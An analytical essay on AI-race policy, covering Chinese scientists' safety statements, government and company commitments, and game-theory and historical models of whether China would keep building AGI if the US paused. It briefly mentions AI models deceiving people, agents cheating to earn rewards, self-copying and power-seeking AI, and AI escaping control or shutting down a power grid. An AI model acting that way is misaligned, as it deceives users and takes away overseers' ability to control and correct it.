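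Huang expects AGI in about 2045, which would leave plenty of time to build shields. His argument is much weaker if AGI arrives in a few years. He has also called for putting as much into dealing with the risks as into development, though he doubted that anyone would. Logogram points out that his own academy has produced little safety research.

Zhou Bowen, who runs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed the "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should improve at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. Taken literally, this would require a laboratory to slow down whenever safety fell behind. But nobody has a common unit for measuring safety and capability, so a laboratory can always claim to be following the law. Zhou attended the 2025 IDAIS meeting in Shanghai but did not sign its statement.

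Yao has warned that models will deceive people once they become capable enough, according to MIRI. But Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports that he also thinks AI can improve people's lives everywhere if governments manage its safety well, and that he wants Shanghai to become a world centre for this work.

Xue Lan argued for cooperation in Washington on 30 April 2026, at Senator Bernie Sanders's event on existential risk from AI. The four speakers, who included Zeng, agreed that losing control of AI was a plausible outcome if nobody acted. In the transcript, Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), Xue called the idea that the US and China are in an AI race an "inaccurate narrative". He said the real competition is between companies trying to offer the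 best models while minimising the risks. He proposed that the two countries work together on safety standards, safety technology and emergency procedures.

Xue offered no limit on Chinese AI. When Sanders asked how China regulates the risks, Xue described "agile" governance, in which officials make imperfect rules quickly, fix them later, and avoid heavy punishment when a nudge is enough. He made an exception for clear dangers to the public. So far the government has not put self-improving AI in that category, though doing so would matter a great deal.

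These people may not mean what they say, since Chinese scientists rarely contradict the Party in public, and the Party sometimes tells prominent people what to say. But Logogram notes that they have considerable freedom on questions the leadership hasn't settled, and that most of the remarks it collected were in Chinese, often to entirely Chinese audiences. That makes it unlikely that the remarks were meant to fool foreigners. Some signatories may also have commercial motives. For example, Tian Tian, who signed the Beijing and Shanghai statements, runs RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems.

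### From scientists to the state

These scientists have several ways to reach officials. The Carnegie Endowment describes Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council. Xue, Yao and Fu Ying are also leading figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. After the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. They met senior officials again in Shanghai the next year.

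The best example of their influence is the call for AI to always remain under human control. An expert committee that Xue chaired and Zeng sat on made this call in 2021, and Xi repeated it in Shanghai in July 2026.

The red lines may have had a similar effect. Six months after officials heard about them, Chinese regulators included the danger of AI that copies itself and seeks power in the first edition of their voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework. This closely resembles the red lines, but people worried about AI discuss these dangers worldwide, so the drafters could have learned of them elsewhere.

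Some of the scientists now help write standards. Zhou chairs an official working group on AI safety standards, and one of his deputies is Wei Kai of CAICT, who signed the Shanghai statement. At the working group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety group Concordia AI. Another deputy comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so the working group also has to address the state's older security concerns.

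The table compares some of the experts' proposals with what China has done.

| Proposal | What China has done |
|---|---|
| Register models and training runs above a set size or capability | Companies file the algorithms behind public services, but not training runs |
| Spend a third of AI research budgets on safety | No such requirement |
| Prove that a very capable model is safe before releasing it | Public chatbots need approval, but the tests are mainly about content |
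| Prepare emergency plans for AI incidents | A standards body issued guidelines in 2025, and China agreed on an incident channel with Washington |
| Let the government pause dangerous AI development | Not in any AI law |

The emergency guidelines are the closest match, but AI Safety in China reports that they mention frontier risks only briefly. It also reports that the proposal to allow pauses came in late 2025 from a senior legal scholar, who wanted the central government to be able to stop the development or deployment of AI that threatened human existence. In October 2026, experts were still circulating drafts of a general AI law.

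The scientists who advise China's top leaders may also be different people from those who issue the warnings. Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning both lectured the Politburo on AI, and neither is on the IDAIS lists for 2023 to 2025. Someone who judges Chinese policy by Yao's warnings has to explain why those warnings would matter more than Gao's talk of great power competition.

The evidence suggests the scientists can put a danger on the government's agenda and influence how officials describe it. They have not persuaded the government to adopt a binding limit on frontier AI.

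### What a signature is worth

A signature is weak evidence of restraint because people who would never hold back can sign too. Suppose we think there is a 25% chance that a company would really sacrifice something for safety, which means odds of 1 to 3. New evidence changes the odds like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the act if the company is serious ÷ chance of the act if it isn't)

In an invented example, we start with a 25% chance that a company is serious about safety. Suppose 90% of serious companies would sign a pledge, but so would 60% of the others, because signing is easy and looks good. A signature then multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises our estimate to 33%. If 30% of serious companies would delay a valuable model for safety, compared with 3% of the others, a delay multiplies the odds by ten and raises the estimate from 25% to 77%.

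We shouldn't conclude too much from inaction. In the same example, most serious companies never delay a model either, so seeing no delay lowers the estimate only to 19%.

A Chinese professor takes some political risk by joining a foreign campaign to ban a technology that the state is promoting. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the October 2025 statement more than two months before People's Daily covered the subject sympathetically, so their signatures are good evidence of what they believe. But they don't run frontier AI companies, so they would lose much less from a ban than the people who do.

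### What the companies have done

Zhipu has signed more safety promises than most Chinese developers, so it is a useful test case. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to publish, by the Paris summit in February 2025, the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

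Zhipu missed the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) named five companies that had published fuller safety frameworks, all American or British. It found those frameworks weak as well, because they sometimes lacked numerical limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. But outsiders can at least hold these companies to a published text.

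Seventeen Chinese companies have also made voluntary commitments through the country's AI Industry Alliance, according to China Daily, and leading companies signed an updated version in July 2025. The original promises included setting up safety teams, testing models for weaknesses and being more open, all of which a company could do without delaying any model's release.

The most developed Chinese rules for when to stop AI work come from Zhou's Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI that sets yellow lines for early warnings and red lines for intolerable risks. If a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment. The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as hacking, help with biological weapons, deception and self-copying. It found that some crossed yellow lines but none crossed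 a red line. Publishing such results is useful, but the laboratory doesn't build China's leading models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have no obligation to follow its rules.

Outsiders also do much of the other published testing. CAICT has run safety tests with the industry alliance since April 2024, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Concordia AI tests models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including DeepSeek, for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* explains that developers' own assessments follow no common standard and have no independent checks. In May 2026 Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its measures of risk had risen severalfold.

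Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* has followed some practical steps that Chinese developers did take in the autumn of 2026. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, Moonshot restricted Kimi's use for hacking, ByteDance created a safety department, and DeepSeek worked on stopping its agents from cheating to earn rewards. DeepSeek's work is the weakest evidence of restraint, because it would have had reason to do this anyway, since customers don't want agents that cheat. Moonshot gave up a little business by restricting Kimi, but people who download a Kimi model can remove its safeguards.

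Zhipu's staged release is the most interesting of these steps, because a company that delays full access to its best model risks losing customers to rivals. But the release still ended with a powerful hacking model that anyone could download. Anthropic gave up more when it kept Mythos Preview from general release. It would be much stronger evidence of restraint if a Chinese developer also withheld a flagship model from general release, or dropped a plan for self-training because it couldn't show the result would be safe.

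## Would China build AGI if the United States slowed down?

China would probably keep working toward AGI if the United States stopped, because its leading AI companies want to build it and Beijing has shown no sign of stopping them. But without the United States to follow, China might need years longer to get there. It might be willing to stop if both countries stopped together and could check on each other, but no American government has offered China such a deal.

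### A follower without a leader

Suppose the United States is 24 months from AGI at its present speed, and China is 8 months behind. If neither country changes speed, China reaches AGI in 32 months.

Now suppose the United States stops today and never restarts. China spends the first 8 months catching up, then has to do the remaining work itself. If it does that at 0.4 of the old American speed, 24 months of American progress takes it 60 months:

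8 + 24 ÷ 0.4 = 68 months

So the American halt delays Chinese AGI by three years, from 32 months to 68. These numbers are only illustrative, since an 8-month lag is at the long end of those measured and nobody knows how far away AGI is. But the calculation shows that China's speed matters more than its lag. Halving the lag to 4 months shortens the wait only from 68 months to 64, while doubling China's speed to 0.8 shortens it to 38.

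If the United States pauses and then resumes at its old speed, it reaches AGI 24 months after the pause ends. The table shows how long it could pause and still reach AGI no later than China.

| China's speed without a leader | China reaches AGI after | Longest American pause that doesn't lose the race |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 32 months | 8 months |
| 0.8 | 38 months | 14 months |
| 0.6 | 48 months | 24 months |
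| 0.4 | 68 months | 44 months |
| 0.2 | 128 months | 104 months |

If the United States paused for two years, it would still reach AGI first unless China's speed without a leader were above 0.6. People who agree about the rest of the race argument could therefore disagree about a two-year pause if they estimate that speed differently.

A pause could give China a long lead even if the United States still reached AGI first. If China progressed at 0.4 times the normal American speed, it would overtake a paused United States in month 8. After a two-year pause, the United States wouldn't retake the lead until about month 35. Someone who worries about Chinese hacking has reason to dislike China having the best AI in the world for more than two years. The lead might be shorter in practice, because American labs could copy Chinese models in the meantime.

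Nobody has measured how fast China would move alone. It has roughly a seventh of America's AI computing power. If research speed grew with the square root of computing power, which is a guess, China's speed would be √(1/7), or about 0.38, times America's. With Liang Wenfeng's estimate of a twentieth, it would be 0.22 times. China might move faster than this because its researchers are skilled at saving compute, but no Chinese lab has yet been first to a major new ability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give a general reason to think leading is harder than following: extra computing power and data bring diminishing gains at the frontier, while a follower can learn from the leader's models.

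China's speed could also change during the pause. If Beijing saw a chance to win and mobilised, raising its speed from 0.4 to 0.8 after two years, China would reach AGI in 46 months instead of 68.

Theft could have a similar effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security. Only level 5 withstands a priority operation by a well-resourced state, and experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3. The most damaging theft would be the one Aschenbrenner described, in which the stolen model can do AI research. So it would be safer to pause before American labs have such a model, or after they have learned to protect it.

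### When does China's choice matter?

The follower model assumes that China wants to continue. A second model from game theory is about how much that matters to the American decision.

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both betrayed. In the example below, higher payoffs are better for the United States, and *p* is the chance that China restrains itself.

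| | China restrains itself | China races | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States restrains itself | 3 | 1 | 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* |
| United States races | 4 | 2 | 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p* |

Racing is better by exactly 1, whatever *p* is. The United States would do better by racing even if it were certain that China would stop. Evidence about China's intentions is therefore irrelevant to the American decision.

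Now swap the two payoffs in the column where China restrains itself, so that stopping together is better than racing alone:

| | China restrains itself | China races | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States restrains itself | 4 | 1 | 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* |
| United States races | 3 | 2 | 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* |

Restraint is better when 1 + 3*p* is more than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is more than one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, but either hunter can catch a hare alone. In this game the American decision depends on what China is likely to do.

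Anyone who says that America would slow down if China did is using the second table. In the first, America would race even if China had stopped. The popular argument that Thompson keeps hearing therefore describes a stag hunt in which *p* is very low, and whether it holds depends on the facts about China.

The risk of losing control is the main reason to prefer the second table. Suppose it is worth 4 to win the race and keep control of AGI, and −6 to lose control. If racing alone carries a risk *r* of losing control, its average payoff is:

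4(1 − *r*) − 6*r* = 4 − 10*r*

This falls below 3, the value of stopping together in the first table, once *r* exceeds 10%. The full race argument assumes that racing makes loss of control more likely. The more seriously its supporters take that premise, the weaker their case that racing is best whatever China does.

These tables fit the camps of experts that Amadori and colleagues describe. Those who expect the winner to dominate the world are likely to see the payoffs in the first table. Those who expect humanity to lose control would choose the second, or think that restraint is better whatever China does. A third group expects AI to replace much human work without giving anyone military supremacy. In their view, a country that races while the other holds back wins markets, and that is hardly worth risking a catastrophe.

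Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma is real, but he doubts that superintelligence would give China a decisive strategic advantage. He said specialists in nuclear security find the idea very hard to accept. If he is right, racing alone is worth less than its supporters think, which is another reason to prefer the second table.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go from one game to the other in steps. They start with a prisoner's dilemma and lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race, because of the added risk of catastrophe. They argue in part that if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. Finally, they raise the payoff for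 stopping together from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the dangers and might also make war less likely.

With their final numbers, restraint is better if *p* is more than one third. But before the last step, restraint could at best equal racing, and only if China was certain to stop. Their result therefore depends on how much good cooperation would do, as well as on the dangers of racing. They say readers should take only the order of the payoffs seriously, and the order alone doesn't determine how high *p* has to be.

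They also don't say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. Restraint would be hardest to defend in that case, because a Chinese AI that escaped control could harm Americans whether or not the United States had raced. Staying out would still be better if a second racer made escape much more likely, but joining might add little risk if most of it existed already.

Lawfare points out that if the United States and China are nearly level, each has a real chance of losing, so the race is worth less to both. But being so close could also make each country more afraid of stopping, because a small delay could put it behind.

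### One round or many?

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a game that the United States and China play only once. In this game, they sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, objects that real countries act many times, talk to each other and can see each other's actions, so each can start by cooperating and then copy the other's last move. He thinks the commercial contest is a repeated stag hunt and the military one a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

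Repetition encourages countries to cooperate only if they can punish cheating in a later round. They would have no such chance if the first country to build AGI could permanently dominate the others. Graylin doubts that any such lead would last, and points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years. His argument from repetition is stronger for the years before AGI, when each country can still respond to what the other does.

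*The Selfish Moratorium*, a paper from an ethics group at KU Leuven in Belgium, argues that a pause can be in a country's own interest under certain conditions. It leaves open whether those conditions now hold, a question that evidence about China can help answer.

### Does racing create the rival it fears?

The tables so far treat China's choice as separate from America's. In reality Chinese leaders can see what the United States does and respond. Let *a* be the chance that China restrains itself if the United States races, and *b* the chance if the United States stops. In the prisoner's dilemma table, racing is now worth 2 + 2*a* and stopping is worth 1 + 2*b*. Stopping is better if:

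*b* − *a* > ½

So China's intentions can matter even in a prisoner's dilemma, if American policy has a large effect on them. A smaller effect is enough in a stag hunt. If China would certainly race if America did, stopping is better when *b* is more than one third.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think *b* is substantially higher than *a*. When one country races, its rival may decide that it has to race too or be dominated. The rival may also conclude that an agreement is impossible, even if both countries would have preferred one. So people who race because they think the other side is bound to race could cause it to do so.

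Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, goes further. Rendall and colleagues quote him calling the story of China racing to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying that the actual AGI race is mostly between American companies. If he is right, those companies could slow down together without waiting for Beijing. But he agrees with advocates of racing that AI might one day let the leader keep its advantage permanently.

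Some evidence suggests that American talk of a race affects China. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a snowball effect in which American technology controls and Chinese retaliation lead to stronger measures each time.

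This evidence shows that the race story makes Chinese advocates of caution less persuasive, but not that they would have won without it. Liang has his own reasons for wanting AGI, and would have them even if Washington had never mentioned a race. Thompson reports that experts have become less certain that China isn't seriously pursuing AGI, partly because of what Liang told his investors at a meeting. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the passages above before that meeting became public, and they describe the Chinese government better than DeepSeek.

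American policy probably affects how hard China races, but it seems much less likely that an American halt alone would now raise the chance of Chinese restraint by more than half.

### Why China might carry on anyway

China's companies would hold back only if the government ordered them to. It could give that order, since it already decides when companies may release chatbots. But when it had the chance in 2026, it instead issued voluntary guidance, turned down an American proposal to slow down, and agreed to talks. An American halt would remove one reason for Chinese companies to hurry, but they would still have competitors at home and, for the first time, a good chance of taking the lead.

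A government's intentions can also change faster than outsiders expect. Stalin had only a small nuclear programme until August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He then ordered a crash effort, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. It was a fast follower, copying an American design that spies had supplied. Someone who judged Soviet aims by the size of the programme in early 1945 would have been badly wrong by the end of the year.

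The Soviet case also partly supports the critics, because an American success set off the crash effort. China's leaders might respond the same way if an American lab announced AGI.

China could also do some of the work in secret. A large data centre is hard to hide, but a small team looking for a better training method, such as continual learning, which Liang hopes to achieve, could work in an ordinary office. American intelligence might notice when China began using such a discovery on a large scale, but would be much less likely to notice the discovery itself.

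### Rivals that others misjudged

The Soviet bomb is one of several cases in which a country misread its rival's weapons programme. The mistakes went in both directions.

American and British scientists feared from 1939 that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In 1942 German officials decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and kept only a modest research programme. The Allies didn't know this and built their own bomb as fast as they could. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project because its original purpose no longer applied, but almost everyone else stayed. If an American AGI project began because of China, evidence that China wasn't racing might not be enough to stop it.

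The second case is the missile gap. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans believed it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. Some official forecasts for the middle of 1961 were as high as 200. In September 1961, American intelligence used satellite photographs to cut its estimate of how many the Soviet Union had to between 10 and 25, and the real number was probably about four.

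The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union began its own large build-up, and by 1970 it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, said in a 1967 speech that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one, and that the United States would have built fewer weapons if it had known more about Soviet plans. This episode is the best historical support for the claim that a country can create the rival it fears by racing.

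People with the best access to information don't always correct such mistakes. Rendall and colleagues compare AI companies that lobby about China with earlier groups that had inside knowledge, benefited from competitive policies, and exaggerated foreign threats. The US Air Force, for example, wanted more missiles and gave some of the highest estimates of how many the Soviets had.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest historical warning for anyone who wants to stop alone. President Nixon ended America's offensive programme in November 1969 without waiting for Moscow. Both countries then signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the weapons but didn't provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker and eventually employed tens of thousands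 of people.

Anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old sites in 1991. The United States had halted its own programme, but Soviet scientists couldn't check this and didn't believe it.

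These cases are too few to show how often countries overestimate their rivals, but they do show that mistakes about a rival's capabilities are easier to correct than mistakes about its intentions. Satellites settled the missile question within about a year because missiles are large and stand outdoors, but they couldn't reveal what scientists were doing inside a drug company. In AI, data centres are as visible as missile sites, but research methods are as easy to hide as germs.

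### How China changed its mind about climate change

China's leaders have changed their minds about a global danger before. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) argues that they treated climate change largely as other countries' problem until the late 2000s, when they came to see it as their own.

China took part in the UN's climate science panel from its founding in 1988, but resisted binding limits on emissions. In the 1980s and 1990s, as its factories grew, peak demand for power often exceeded supply by 10 to 20%. In 2007 President Hu Jintao still said that rich countries should cut their emissions first, because economic development was the priority for poorer ones. Some Chinese commentators described climate policy as a "low-carbon conspiracy" (低碳阴谋) by the West to hold China back. Chinese state media made much the same complaint about the American proposal to slow AI in September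 2026.

Chan identifies a four-year study involving twelve Chinese government agencies as a turning point. Its 2006 report found that climate change was already threatening China's ecosystems and food supply, for instance by worsening droughts. After Beijing made clean technology central to its five-year plan in 2011, the conspiracy theories disappeared from public debate, possibly because of censorship.

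Chan thinks the leaders' concern is sincere because China is trying to move away from coal, which it has in abundance, and to cut emissions from steel, aluminium and cement. If they cared only about depending less on foreign oil and gas, they could burn more coal. This is good evidence that they have another motive, though it could also be cleaner air in Chinese cities.

He concludes that Beijing would take the largest AI risks more seriously if it saw them as a danger to China rather than a foreign demand, whether or not it believed AGI was near. An AI agent that shut down a Chinese power grid might persuade officials more quickly than any American argument about superintelligence. If Chinese ministries studied how losing control of AI would affect China, as the 2006 study did for climate change, that would suggest Beijing's view had begun to change.

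The comparison is less encouraging about speed. About 18 years passed between China joining the climate panel and the 2006 report, and China's emissions kept rising for many years afterwards. If AGI is a few years away, a change that slow would come too late. Climate policy also gave China new export industries in solar panels, batteries and electric cars. Training fewer powerful models would not create a comparable export business, although Chinese companies could sell tools that make AI safer.

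### Stopping alone and stopping together

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a strong reason not to trust a rival to follow a good example, but a much weaker reason to reject an agreement with inspections, which the 1972 convention lacked. Many people who make the race argument overlook this difference. They go from "China would carry on if we stopped" to "China would never agree to stop", although the evidence for the first claim is much better.

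An agreement would change the choice China's leaders face. If the United States stops alone, they can benefit from that and continue their own work. Under an agreement, they would know that the United States would start again if they broke it. They might still refuse, but their rejection of Amodei's proposal in September 2026 is only weak evidence that they would, because he also wanted to preserve America's lead.

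*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, presents cooperation that includes China as an alternative to racing. This cooperation would depend on shared safety standards, controls on computing power, and verification, meaning ways for each country to check whether the other is keeping its promises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification from enforcement, which penalizes countries that break their promises. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point but admit that few detailed proposals exist. They also warn that inspectors could learn commercial or military secrets, so verification methods would have to reveal as little as possible beyond whether a country is keeping its promises.

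The follower model can be used to estimate roughly how quickly inspectors would have to detect cheating. Suppose both countries stop with China 8 months behind, then China cheats for a year before anyone notices. It spends 8 months catching up and 4 months moving ahead at 0.4 times the old American speed, so it ends up 1.6 months ahead. If the United States cheats for a year instead, its lead grows from 8 months to 20. Inspectors who needed a year to detect cheating might therefore be good enough for the United States, but China would have good reason to reject them.

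China would also have to accept second place, at least for as long as the halt lasted. A fairer agreement could let China catch up before both countries stopped, but it would be hard to win support for that in Washington. Alternatively, an agreement could set a level of capability that neither country could exceed, which would let China close the gap without obliging the United States to help.

No agreement of this kind would last forever. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which inspectors couldn't monitor. They think countries could cooperate more easily on AI safety research, because no country wants its rival to lose control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An American lab that found a reliable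 way to control advanced AI would have a similar reason to share it with DeepSeek.

The United States could also slow down and threaten to sabotage any Chinese project that got too far ahead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a system called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which every major power makes this threat. The sabotage would start with covert action and cyberattacks, with missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might delay AGI, but not permanently, since algorithms and chips would keep improving. Sabotage could also start a war between nuclear powers if one of them misjudged what the other was building.

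*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that any American AGI project develop verification technology from the start and keep the option of giving up the race. This makes sense even for someone who expects China to refuse a deal, because without working inspections the United States couldn't accept one if China's position changed.

As a first step, the United States could pause for six months and offer to extend the pause if China joined. If China kept moving at full speed, the United States would still be ahead at the end with an 8-month lead, but not with a 4-month lead. The pause's length would therefore have to depend on an honest estimate of the gap, including models that labs haven't released.

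A six-month American pause would test what Beijing is willing to do, but we would learn very little about how fast China can move alone, because Chinese labs would spend the whole six months catching up with work that American labs had already finished. We could see how fast they move without a leader only if the pause lasted longer than the American lead, and by then China would be ahead.
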